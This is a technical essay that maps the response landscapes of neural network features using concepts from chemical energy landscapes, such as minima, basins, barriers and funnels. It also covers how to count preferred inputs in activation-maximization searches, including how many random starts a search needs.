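# Mapping the response landscapes of neural network features with methods from chemical energy landscapes

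## Features, preferred inputs and energy landscapes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bell pepper", through layers of simple computing units. Each unit produces a number, its activation, which depends on the input. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, often start by asking which inputs give a single unit a high activation. They usually answer this by using a program to search for the image that raises the activation most, and they read that image as a summary of what the unit detects.

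The picture shows one point of a function that assigns a value to every possible image. Chemists have long worked with a similar function, a molecule's energy, which depends on the positions of its atoms. They have methods for listing the shapes a molecule can settle into and for measuring how much energy it takes to get from one shape to another. The same methods could map the inputs that drive a unit. Researchers have tried some of these methods on network features, and others only on molecules or on other functions of a network. Nobody appears to have applied the whole set to single features of a trained classifier or language model.

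### A feature as a function

A feature here is anything inside a network whose activation is a single number for each input. The simplest example is a unit. Convolutional image networks apply the same detector at every position in the image, and the copies form a channel, whose activations can be summed to give one number. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of many units. Each of these features is a function f(x) of the input x, with the network's weights held fixed. For CaffeNet, the image classifier used in much of the early work, x is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

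The values of f over all inputs in a stated space make up the feature's response landscape, which neuroscientists call a tuning landscape. The approach of studying a feature through its responses to inputs comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing it images, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019).

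With an artificial network there is no need to guess which images to show. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization, the search for an input that makes a feature respond as strongly as possible. The search starts from an image of random pixels, x₀. The program computes the gradient ∇f, which gives for every pixel how much a small change in it would raise the activation, then moves the whole image a short way along the gradient and repeats:

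xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∇f(xₜ)

Here ε is the step size. The procedure uses the same calculus as training a network, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average size (the norm) of the images in their dataset, because otherwise a search can raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

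Rescaling is not enough for large photographs. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper and that looks to a person like coloured noise. Most later methods therefore subtract a penalty R(x) for unrealistic images, such as one that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇f(xₜ) − ε₂ ∇R(xₜ)

Others use a generator, a second network that turns a short code into an image, and adjust the code instead of the pixels. The basic rule has hardly changed since 2009. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it for 1,000 steps per image to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

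A preferred input is a local maximum of f, where no small change to the input raises the activation. A search for a preferred input produces a picture called a feature visualization.

### Why one image, or nine

Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. They wrote that if different starting points led to different maxima, one could average the results, pick the strongest or display them all. Picking the strongest is practical when someone has to look at the results for a layer of hundreds or thousands of units.

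The other common practice is to run a large image collection through the network and show the nine images that activate the feature most. These are at least real photographs, but the collection may not contain an image that reveals what the feature responds to, and a photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the feature depends on the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this ambiguity as a main reason to optimize an image instead, because a synthetic image separates what causes the activation from what often accompanies the cause.

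Neither the nine photographs that activate a feature most nor a single optimized image shows how many visibly different kinds of input, called facets, drive the feature. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a classifier's "grocery store" unit, which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the car park. All nine photographs can come from one facet, and the optimized image usually shows one facet or an awkward mixture. The strongest input also doesn't show what activates the feature moderately.

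Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimized image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. One real image that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Other features are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to unrelated things.

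### A molecule with two shapes

Formic acid, HCOOH, has five atoms and two stable shapes, called trans and cis. The shapes differ in which way the hydrogen of the OH group points, and rotation about a single bond converts one into the other. The energy of the molecule as a function of its atoms' positions is its potential energy surface. Both shapes are minima of that surface, so any small distortion raises the energy. A molecule that starts in an arbitrary shape and follows the steepest path downhill on the surface will end up trans or cis. All the starting shapes that lead to the same minimum form that minimum's basin.

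To change from trans to cis, the molecule has to cross an energy barrier between the two basins. The highest point on the lowest-energy route is the transition state. It is a saddle point, where the energy falls along the route towards a minimum on each side and rises in every other direction. Chemists can test for this by computing vibrational frequencies at a stationary point. A minimum has only real frequencies, while a transition state has exactly one imaginary frequency, which corresponds to the downhill direction. Rivilla, Sanz-Novo and San Andrés (2026) did this for each stationary point in *Interstellar stereoisomerism*, a review of such molecules in space. Where the literature gave no barrier height, they rotated the bond in 72 steps of 5 degrees and let the rest of the molecule relax at each step.

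The barrier is the energy a molecule needs to get from a minimum to the pass, so it depends on the starting side. According to *The trans/cis ratio of formic, HCOOH, and thioformic, HC(O)SH, acids* (2021), the cis shape lies 4.04 kilocalories per mole above trans and the pass lies 7.33 above cis, so the climb from trans is about 11.4. The two directions are easy to confuse. Rivilla and colleagues list 7.3 as the barrier out of the lower-energy shape, which is trans, but by the 2021 figures that is the barrier from cis. The height of a pass is also harder to determine than the depth of a minimum, even for a molecule of five atoms. Cuadrado, Goicoechea and colleagues (2016), in *Trans-cis molecular photoswitching in interstellar Space*, cite an older and higher value for the climb from trans, equivalent to about 13.8.

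How much a barrier matters depends on temperature. Cuadrado and colleagues estimate the barrier from trans to cis at roughly 7,000 kelvin in temperature units, while interstellar clouds are typically at 10 to 300 kelvin, so a molecule in one basin stays there. In thermal equilibrium at 300 kelvin, only about one molecule in 700 would be cis. Yet at the edge of the Orion Bar, a cloud under strong ultraviolet light, they found only 2.8 trans molecules for each cis one. They propose that a molecule absorbs a photon, which lifts it over the barrier, and then drops back into either shape. The number of molecules in a basin therefore depends on how they got there as well as on the basin's depth.

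Formic acid is too simple to have funnels. A funnel is a group of basins that lead downhill, over small barriers, to one lowest minimum. Doye, Miller and Wales, in *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, studied a model cluster of 38 atoms with two of them. The lowest minimum of all lies at the bottom of a narrow funnel, and the second lowest at the bottom of a much wider one. In the great majority of simulations in which the cluster cools gradually, it enters the wide funnel and stays trapped there. (Doye and colleagues use "basin" for a set of minima that are mutually reachable below a given energy. Here the word always means the catchment of one minimum.)

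### From activation to energy

These terms can be applied to a feature by defining the energy as the negative of its response, E(x) = −f(x). Strong responses then have low energies, and activation maximization becomes descent into a minimum. If the search includes a penalty R(x) for unrealistic images, the energy includes it too, so E(x) = −f(x) + R(x).

| Molecule | Feature |
|---|---|
| Positions of the atoms | Pixel values, or the code of a generator |
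| Potential energy | Negative activation, plus any penalty |
| Stable shape (minimum) | Preferred input |
| Basin | All inputs from which steepest descent in E leads to the same preferred input |
| Transition state | The input at the top of a lowest pass between two basins |
| Barrier | The rise in E from a preferred input to the pass, by the lowest known path |
| Funnel | A group of preferred inputs that lead over small barriers to the strongest of them |
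| Shapes of equal energy | Level set: all inputs that give the feature the same activation |

Suppose a feature has two preferred inputs, with activations of 10 and 8, and the lowest activation on the best known path between them is 5. With no penalty, the two inputs have energies of −10 and −8, and the highest energy on the path is −5. The barrier is therefore 5 from the stronger input and 3 from the weaker one. For a surface with many minima, chemists draw the minima and barriers as a tree called a disconnectivity graph, whose branches join at the energies where basins become connected.

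Chemists have already applied their methods to the training error of neural networks. In *Perspective: Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning*, Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) treated this error as the energy and the network's weights as the coordinates, so each minimum is a trained network. On a response landscape the weights are fixed and each minimum is an image, so results about one landscape do not carry over to the other.

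Once f is an energy, the worth of a single picture depends on the shape of the surface, and three cases need telling apart:

- The feature has one dominant preferred input. The surface has a single funnel, the other minima are variants of the lowest one, and a single picture is a fair summary.
- Several preferred inputs compete. They have similar activations and high barriers between them, like the two shapes of formic acid with a smaller gap in energy, and an honest summary needs a picture of each.
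- No single image represents the landscape. The minima may be numerous and unlike one another with none standing out, or very different inputs may lie on one broad level set and drive the feature equally well.

### Where the analogy is weak

Physics fixes the energy differences between a molecule's shapes on a scale that is the same for every molecule, whereas the activations of network units have no common scale. In many networks, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights would leave the network's output unchanged but double the height of every barrier on that unit's response surface.

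Whether one barrier is larger than another can depend on the scale used to record the activation. Suppose we replace f(x) with g(f(x)), where g is any smooth, strictly increasing function. The new gradient is g′(f(x)) ∇f(x), which points in the same direction as the old one, so the minima, transition states and basins stay where they were. The heights also keep their order, but the differences between them can change, and barriers are differences in height. If there is a penalty R, rescaling f also changes its weight relative to R, which can move the minima.

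A feature has no temperature either. At 300 kelvin the thermal energy of a molecule is around 0.6 kilocalories per mole, which is why a barrier of 7 kilocalories per mole counts as high. No comparable thermal motion moves an image from one preferred input to another. Researchers can add random noise to each step of the search, which then draws samples from a probability distribution over images, as Nguyen and colleagues describe in their 2019 survey. Ballard and colleagues likewise introduce a quantity T that "plays the role of temperature". Researchers choose both the noise level and the value of T. A barrier on a response landscape can show how hard it is for a search to cross from one basin to another, but it does not predict how often anything happens inside the network.

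Basins also depend on how one measures distance between images. Olah and colleagues point out that changing the coordinates of the search, for example from an image's pixels to the strengths of its coarse and fine patterns, leaves the minima in place but enlarges some basins and shrinks others. The same starting image can then lead to a different preferred input.

### Early results on random restarts

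The first evidence about how many preferred inputs a feature has came from repeating the search from different random starts. Erhan and colleagues tested two kinds of early deep network, trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For units in the third layer, most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They called the result surprising and concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units' responses had close to a single peak. They also reported that on 20-by-20-pixel patches the searches no longer converged to one optimum.

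Nguyen and colleagues (2016) contrasted this finding with *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015), in which Wei, Zhou and colleagues obtained images of different facets for the same output unit. However, the two papers broadly agree on the effect of random restarts alone. Wei and colleagues got their variety by using masks to switch off parts of the network during the search, which changes the function that the search maximizes. When they compared two masks, each with two random starts, the mask affected the style of the object more than the start did.

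Searches that start from real images give different results. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of training images from different clusters of one class, such as ostrich heads against the sky and distant ostriches on a plain, and started searches from eight blends of the two. The results often showed one facet or the other and seldom combined them, as one would expect if the blends crossed a boundary between basins. However, some searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers ended in what looked like whole peppers. The researchers suggested, among other explanations, that whole peppers have a much larger basin because they are more common in the training data, but they did not measure basin sizes.

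Agreement between random restarts is therefore weak evidence for a single peak. If a basin captures one random start in ten, nine starts will all miss it about 39 per cent of the time, and images of random pixels may all begin on the same side of the landscape. Agreement is misleading for the 38-atom cluster, where most cooling runs end in a funnel that does not contain the lowest minimum.

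## Turning a feature into an energy surface

To define a landscape from the formula E(x) = −f(x) + R(x), a researcher has to choose which number in the network to use as f, which images to allow as x, what penalty R to use, and when to count two images as the same. Each choice can create, merge or remove preferred inputs, so two careful studies of the same feature can report different numbers of them.

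### Before or after the ReLU

In many image networks, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The value before or after the ReLU can serve as the activation. If the value after is used, every image with a negative sum has an activation of exactly zero. The gradient is also zero there, so a search that starts in such a region does not move.

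Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, using a function whose best input is obvious. The function sums ReLU(xᵢ) over the pixels of a grey-scale image, where −1 is black and 1 is white, so an all-white image maximizes it. A search that starts from noise turns the positive pixels white but leaves the negative ones unchanged.

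Software for feature visualization works around this. The tutorial for the Lucid library targets a channel before its ReLU. The visual library replaces the network's ReLUs for the first 16 steps with versions that let a gradient through. Linse and colleagues use a substitute gradient for the whole search, which treats each ReLU as if it had a small positive slope below zero. On the class units of ResNet18, an image classifier, this raised the mean activation after 500 steps from about 300 to about 330. Such a search is good at finding inputs that strongly activate a feature, but it is unsuitable for measuring basins because it does not follow the steepest path on the surface.

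The ReLU also sets negative sums to zero, which flattens those parts of the landscape. If two preferred inputs have sums of 3 and 2 before the ReLU, and the pass between them is at −4, the barrier from the stronger input is 7 before the ReLU and 3 after it.

Many recent studies replace units with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses a version that keeps the K largest activations for each image and sets the rest to zero. A feature's activation therefore jumps when the feature enters or leaves the top K, which creates cliffs in the landscape. Switching to autoencoder features can still help a great deal. Yamauchi and colleagues searched for images that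 maximized the summed activation of the six features contributing most to a prediction, then tested whether the images preserved what had driven the prediction. For a vision transformer, the top score rose from 0.11 with ordinary units to 0.99 with autoencoder features, but for the convolutional network ResNet-50 it fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

For an output unit, one can also maximize the class probability instead of the unit's raw score, though the two landscapes can have their peaks in different places. *Feature Visualization* warns that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of rival classes, but Nguyen and colleagues note that an image with a high raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well.

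### Why a ReLU network needs a bound or a penalty

For any image, each ReLU in a network is either on or off. As long as none switches, a network built from weighted sums and ReLUs reduces to a linear formula, f(x) = B·x + a, where B holds one weight per pixel and a is a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how the switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided pieces, each with its own B and a.

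The gradient is B everywhere inside a piece. If B is not zero, a small step along B raises f, so no point inside the piece is a peak. If B is zero, the piece is flat. So f has no rounded peaks. It can have a sharp peak where pieces meet, as −|x| does at zero, or no peak at all. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a ray, and Hein and colleagues prove that it eventually enters one piece and stays there. If f rises along the ray in that piece, it rises forever, and the search keeps increasing the image's contrast.

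Real pixels cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. This bound guarantees a maximum, but often places it at the edge of the allowed range, where the gradient is not zero. The bound can also create many local maxima. Linse and colleagues give an example function that rises steeply as a pixel goes from grey to white and gently as it goes from grey to black. With their example values, a white pixel scores 0.98, a black one 0.1 and a mid-grey one 0. If we sum these scores over an image, every pattern of black and white pixels is a local maximum. A ten-by-ten-pixel image has 2¹⁰⁰ of these maxima, about 10³⁰, and the all-white image is the highest.

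The common alternative is a penalty on the squared size of the image. Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018), in *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, use the energy

E(x) = −f(x) + |x|²/(2σ²)

where a larger σ means a weaker penalty. Within one piece, we can replace f(x) by B·x + a and complete the square:

E(x) = |x − σ²B|²/(2σ²) − a − σ²|B|²/2

This is a round bowl with its bottom at x = σ²B. Each piece has one candidate minimum, an image proportional to the piece's weights. The candidate is a minimum only if σ²B lies inside that piece. If it lies outside, descent crosses into another piece, where a different formula applies. Checking every piece would give a complete list of minima, but Hill and colleagues point out that there are far too many pieces to check.

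In a one-pixel example, the strength of the penalty determines which candidates are minima. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1). Below x = 1 the function is flat, so B = 0 and the candidate is x = 0, a blank image, which is always a minimum. Above x = 1, B = 1 and the candidate x = σ² is a minimum only if σ² is greater than 1. With σ² = 0.5, the blank image is the only minimum. With σ² = 1.5, there are two minima, and the blank image has the lower energy, 0 compared with 0.25. With σ² = 4, the minimum at x = σ² has the lower energy, −1. If we used the activation before the ReLU, f(x) = x − 1, there would be one minimum, at σ², for any penalty strength.

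Each piece is a bowl in which the energy curves upward in every direction, so it cannot contain a saddle point, or pass. Every pass lies on a border between pieces, where the slope changes abruptly. Chemists identify a transition state by counting imaginary frequencies, which requires second derivatives that do not exist at such a border. Networks with smooth activation functions avoid this problem.

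### A feature with two templates

Suppose a feature responds to whichever of two templates, w₁ and w₂, matches the image better. Each template is an image of length 1, meaning that its squared pixel values add up to 1, and θ is the angle between them. With σ = 1, the height of the landscape (the negative of the energy) is

−E(x) = max(w₁·x, w₂·x) − ½|x|²

This function has two pieces. In the piece where the first template matches better, B = w₁, so the candidate peak is w₁ itself. It lies in that piece because w₁ matches itself better than it matches w₂. The same holds for w₂, so both templates are peaks, with a height of 1 − ½ = 0.5.

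Any path from one peak to the other must cross the border where the two templates match equally well. The highest point on the border is the average of the templates, (w₁ + w₂)/2. Its match with each template and its squared length both equal cos²(θ/2), so the height of the pass is ½cos²(θ/2).

| Angle between templates | Height of the pass | Barrier with the penalty | Barrier at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
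| 90° | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.293 |
| 60° | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| 30° | 0.4665 | 0.0335 | 0.034 |
| 10° | 0.4962 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |

For the last column, we drop the penalty and keep every image at length 1, much as Erhan and colleagues kept theirs at the average length in the dataset. The peaks then have height 1 and the pass has height cos(θ/2). At 90°, the barrier is half the peak height with the penalty and less than a third of the peak height at fixed length.

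The landscape has two peaks whenever the angle between the templates is above zero. Even templates 10° apart, which are nearly the same image, form separate minima in the energy, though the barrier between them is less than one per cent of the peaks' height. A count of minima therefore means little without a minimum barrier height for treating two minima as separate.

The result also depends on how the network combines the templates. Suppose the feature adds ReLU(w₁·x) and ReLU(w₂·x) instead of taking the larger match. If the templates are less than 90° apart, the only minimum is w₁ + w₂, an image that contains both patterns. If they are more than 90° apart, w₁ and w₂ are also minima. An optimized image that mixes two patterns may therefore be a correct result for a feature that adds up evidence.

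### One position or a whole channel

Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* maximize a whole channel rather than a unit at one position, so a pattern raises the activation wherever it appears. This can multiply the minima. Suppose 16 copies of a detector cover 16 patches that do not overlap, and each patch has two preferred patterns. If the penalty is also a sum over pixels, the patches do not affect one another, and every combination of preferred patterns is a minimum of the summed energy. The channel then has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, minima, compared with 2 for a single position. In a real network the patches overlap, which can rule out some combinations.

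Averaging the 16 copies instead of summing them divides f by 16. If the penalty shrinks by the same factor, so does every barrier. Researchers who report a barrier height for a channel should therefore say whether they summed or averaged the copies.

### Counting copies once

Swapping two identical atoms in a cluster changes the list of coordinates but not the structure or its energy. Doye and Massen's *Characterizing the network topology of the energy landscapes of atomic clusters* gives the number of copies of a minimum as 2N!/h for N identical atoms, where h is the number of rotations and reflections that leave the structure unchanged. A model cluster of seven atoms has 4 distinct minima, or 8,904 counting copies. For 14 atoms the figures are 4,196 and 6.68 × 10¹⁴. Doye and Massen therefore treat all copies as one minimum. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) provides reference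 landscapes for testing machine-learned models of molecular energy. It also counts copies as one minimum, and lists two minima for ethanol and four for paracetamol.

For images, the corresponding copies are shifted or reflected versions of the same pattern. The summed response of a convolutional channel changes little when a pattern moves, except near the edges and where the network skips positions. If the pattern fits in 100 places, the landscape can contain 100 copies of one preferred input. Ordinary pixel distance does not identify them as copies. For example, a thin white bar on a black background, moved sideways by its own width, shares no white pixels with the original, so it is as far from the original as an unrelated pattern with the same number of white pixels.

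Physicists have a distance that handles this. For a model glass, *Potential Energy Landscape and Long Time Dynamics in a Simple Model* takes the smallest distance between two minima over all translations, rotations, reflections and relabellings of the particles. A version for images would be

d(x, y) = min over T of |x − T(y)|

where T ranges over shifts and reflections. Relabelling has no place here because it would scramble the pixels.

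A molecule always has the same energy as its mirror image, but a feature may respond differently to an image and its reflection. If a unit responds more strongly to dogs' heads that face left, merging mirrored copies would hide that difference. One should therefore merge two images only after checking that f gives them nearly the same activation.

Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question how different two images should be and how to measure the difference. *Feature Visualization* compares images by how strongly pairs of channels respond together, summed over all positions, so its measure ignores where a pattern appears. Rewarding such differences changes the energy, and Olah and his co-authors warn that it can make images differ in unnatural ways or add unrelated details such as eyes.

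The search program in *Feature Visualization* can also merge peaks that lie close together, because it in effect climbs the average of f over randomly altered versions of the image. At each step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The averaging also lowers narrow peaks that depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

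### Pixels, waves and phases

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The full set of waves carries the same information as the pixels, so searching over waves instead of pixels only changes the coordinates. As noted earlier, this changes the basins but not the minima. It also doesn't change the barrier heights, because every path in one set of coordinates is a path in the other, with the same energies along it. In this respect, barrier heights are more dependable than basin sizes.

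Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) present a method called MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. It fixes each Fourier magnitude at its average over a set of natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of values to search. They chose phases because people rely on them to recognize objects. They also found that applying the earlier Fourier method to a vision transformer produced images with far more fine detail than photographs contain.

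MACO restricts the landscape to images with fixed Fourier magnitudes. An image can be a minimum within this subset even if changing one of its magnitudes would lower its energy, and the subset excludes preferred inputs with unusual magnitudes. It still contains shifted copies of each image, because moving a pattern, with wrap-around at the edges, changes only the phases.

Some recent methods still search over plain pixels. *SALVE* (2025) does this for sparse-autoencoder features, penalising large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. Gorgun and colleagues, in *VITAL* (2025), replace hand-made penalties with a term that matches the distribution of the image's activations inside the network to the distribution for real images. Participants in their user studies found the resulting images easier to understand than those from earlier methods. With this term, the penalty and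 therefore the landscape depend on the choice of real images.

### What a generator can and cannot draw

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues describe turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image G(h). The energy becomes a function of the code:

E(h) = −f(G(h)) + R(h)

The search can now reach only a curved sheet of at most 4,096 dimensions within CaffeNet's 154,587-dimensional space of images. It cannot find preferred inputs that lie off the sheet. New minima can also appear on the sheet, at images that could be improved by changing individual pixels but not by any small change of code. One minimum can appear twice if two separate codes produce the same image.

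If we ignore penalties, restricting paths to generated images can raise the lowest pass between two images but cannot lower it, because every path through the generator's codes is also a path through pixel space. A lower route in pixel space may run through images that look like noise. A high barrier between two generated images therefore doesn't prove that an equally high barrier separates them in pixel space.

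One purpose of searching over codes is to lose some minima. Hill and colleagues, who mapped energies of this kind, found fewer accidental low-energy regions between meaningful images when they searched this way. But generators also omit things that exist. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. They labelled the objects in real and generated pictures and compared the area that each kind of object covered. People, cars and fences covered less area in the output of a generator trained on churches than in the training photographs. The generator tended to leave these objects out rather than draw them badly. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the same tendency.

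Suppose a feature responds most strongly to fences. If the generator used in the search cannot produce fences, the search would return a sharp, realistic picture of something else, with no sign that fences were missed. One check is to run real photographs through the network. If a photograph activates the feature more than the best generated image does, either the generator cannot produce that input or the search failed to find it. This check cannot detect inputs that are also missing from the photographs.

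### Diffusion models as search spaces

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In *DEXTER* (2025), Carnemolla and colleagues keep such a model fixed and search for a text prompt whose image activates the target. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues object that a prompt can steer the model only towards what words describe, while many features respond to fine visual details that have no name.

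Zhou and colleagues work without prompts. They aim to draw images with probability proportional to p(x) exp(βf(x)), where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model and β sets the weight given to the activation. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives the corresponding energy, up to a constant:

E(x) = −f(x) − (1/β) log p(x)

The penalty is thus the improbability of the image. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image and nudges the current one to raise the activation. Because the program samples images rather than descending to a minimum, it can produce more images from a broad basin than from a deeper but narrower one.

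Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of a sparse-autoencoder variant trained on the vision network DINOv3, with activations at comparable levels. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human ratings averaged 2.92 for this method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method. The ratings do not test whether the images cover everything that drives a feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, by preferring natural images, they may miss unnatural inputs that matter to the network.

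Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualize features of a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They search over the compressed code that the model's decoder turns into a picture, and they penalize code values beyond ±3, which were rare in the decoder's training. Their searches collapsed into noise unless they started from an image the model had produced with the target feature turned up, so the results describe only the landscape near a chosen start. For one feature, a muddy texture became a clean, cable-like structure when they strengthened the random transformations and added a penalty on the code's mean and variance. They suggest that these changes help the search escape poor maxima. However, the changes also alter the energy, so the muddy maximum may no longer exist.

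The landscape also varies with the denoising step at which one measures the feature. One feature produced human figures with an activation of 6.7 at one step and plain images with an activation of 1.8 at another.

In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build part of the landscape in advance by training an encoder to place images with above-average activation around one preset centre and the rest around another. The further an image's activation is from average, the closer it is placed to its centre. To make a preferred image, they move a code towards the first centre and pass the result to a diffusion model. The training objective creates the two clusters, so they are not evidence that the target has two kinds of response. The number of clusters also can't show how many facets the target has, because the training pulls images of unrelated facets towards the same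 centre.

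## Finding the basins

Once the energy E(x) is fixed, a researcher can search for its minima. The simplest method is to descend from many random images and keep every minimum found. Other methods choose their starting images more carefully. With any of these methods, it is hard to tell how many minima the search has missed.

### Many random starts

A multi-start search needs an energy function, a rule for drawing starting images and a rule for when to stop descending. The program repeatedly draws an image, descends to a minimum and records it, producing a list of minima with a hit count for each. Pickard and Needs (2011), in *Ab initio Random Structure Searching*, use the method to predict crystal structures. They scatter atoms at random in a cell of plausible volume and let them relax. For silicon with four atoms per cell, 49 of 1,000 searches ended in the diamond structure, the most stable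 one at the pressure they chose.

Each start requires a full descent, which limits how many starts people use on images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) searched for still images that maximize the response of each of seven visual areas of the human brain, as predicted by a network trained on brain scans. They ran only five searches per area, each of 3,000 gradient steps, because they had a single consumer graphics card. The searches for one area produced the same kind of picture with different geometry. For an area that responds to faces, for example, the images contained eyes, noses and jaws in varying arrangements. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend choosing a representative image by eye from several restarts.

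A descent can also end in the wrong basin, because true steepest descent takes infinitely small steps and a program takes finite ones. Bautista and Corwin (2025), in *Numerically Discovered Inherent States are Always Protocol Dependent in Jammed Packings*, measured this effect in packings of soft spheres by descending from each starting arrangement with step sizes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻². For every start, steps above a certain size led to a different minimum. In a space of many dimensions, a random start is likely to lie near a border between basins. The path then runs along the border towards a saddle point, where a small error carries it to the other side. They conclude that nobody can reliably assign starts to basins for packings of about 64 particles or more. An image has far more coordinates than a packing of that size.

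Faster optimizers make more of these errors. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (2024) compares two common optimizers with a high-precision solver from 10,000 random starts and finds them "fast but inaccurate". Bladon and Bent report that rounding in low-precision arithmetic made even searches with identical random seeds diverge. Such errors make the hit counts depend on the optimizer as well as on the landscape. The list of minima is still valid, because whether a point is a minimum does not depend on how the search reached it.

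### Removing duplicates

To count minima, we have to recognize when two searches have found the same one. Two searches heading for the same minimum can produce different images if they stop early, so we first check that each search has converged. Calef, Griffiths and Schulz (2015), in *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem*, studied points that repel one another on a sphere. They estimate the remaining distance to the minimum by dividing the length of the gradient by the smallest curvature of the energy.

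For a ReLU network with the penalty |x|²/(2σ²), the curvature inside each linear piece is 1/σ² in every direction, so the distance to the minimum is σ²|∇E| if the minimum lies in the same piece. A search that randomly shifts the image at every step never settles, so it needs to finish with ordinary descent, without the shifts.

The next check is the energy. Two converged results that differ clearly in energy are different minima. Results with close energies need a direct comparison, so Calef and colleagues look for a rotation or reflection that lays one arrangement over the other. For 102 points, they found two different arrangements with energies of 5582.23316 and 5582.23321. An energy tolerance of 0.0001 would have merged them, even though the searches reached both repeatedly, 205 and 100 times.

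Bautista and Corwin treat two packings as the same whenever their energies differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰. This test can fail for features at any tolerance, because a feature with two equally long templates has two different peaks of exactly the same height. One also needs to compare the images, using the distance defined earlier, which allows for shifts and reflections.

### How many starts are enough

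Suppose a basin captures a share p of the starts. The chance that n independent starts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance below α, one needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

For a 95 per cent chance of finding a basin that receives 1 per cent of the starts (α = 0.05), n is 299. In *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, de Amorim (2026) lists this formula among the existing rules for restarting a clustering program, which also gets stuck in local minima. He notes that most researchers choose the number of restarts arbitrarily, often 10, 20 or 100, and use the same number for easy and hard problems.

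| Starts | Smallest basin with a 95% chance of being seen | Chance of missing a 1% basin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% of starts | 95% |
| 9 | 28% | 91% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Bladon and Bent used five restarts, which will reliably find a basin only if it captures nearly half of the starts or more. Erhan and colleagues used nine, which does somewhat better. Even 299 starts are too few if there are many small basins. If ten basins each capture 1 per cent of the starts, 299 starts will find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

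Someone who wants only the strongest image needs fewer starts. De Amorim proves that the nth independent search has at most a 1 in n chance of beating all the earlier ones, because each of the n results is equally likely to be the best. After five searches, a sixth has at most a 1 in 6 chance of improving on the best image. Many weaker minima may remain unfound even when another search is unlikely to improve on the best image.

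### Estimating what the search has missed

In practice, nobody knows p for a basin that no search has found. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that almost all of the information about the number of unseen species comes from the rare species, especially those seen once or twice.

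Let f₁ be the number of minima hit exactly once and f₂ the number hit exactly twice, in n searches. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next search finds something new is f₁/n. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of minima is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂)

where S_obs is the number found so far.

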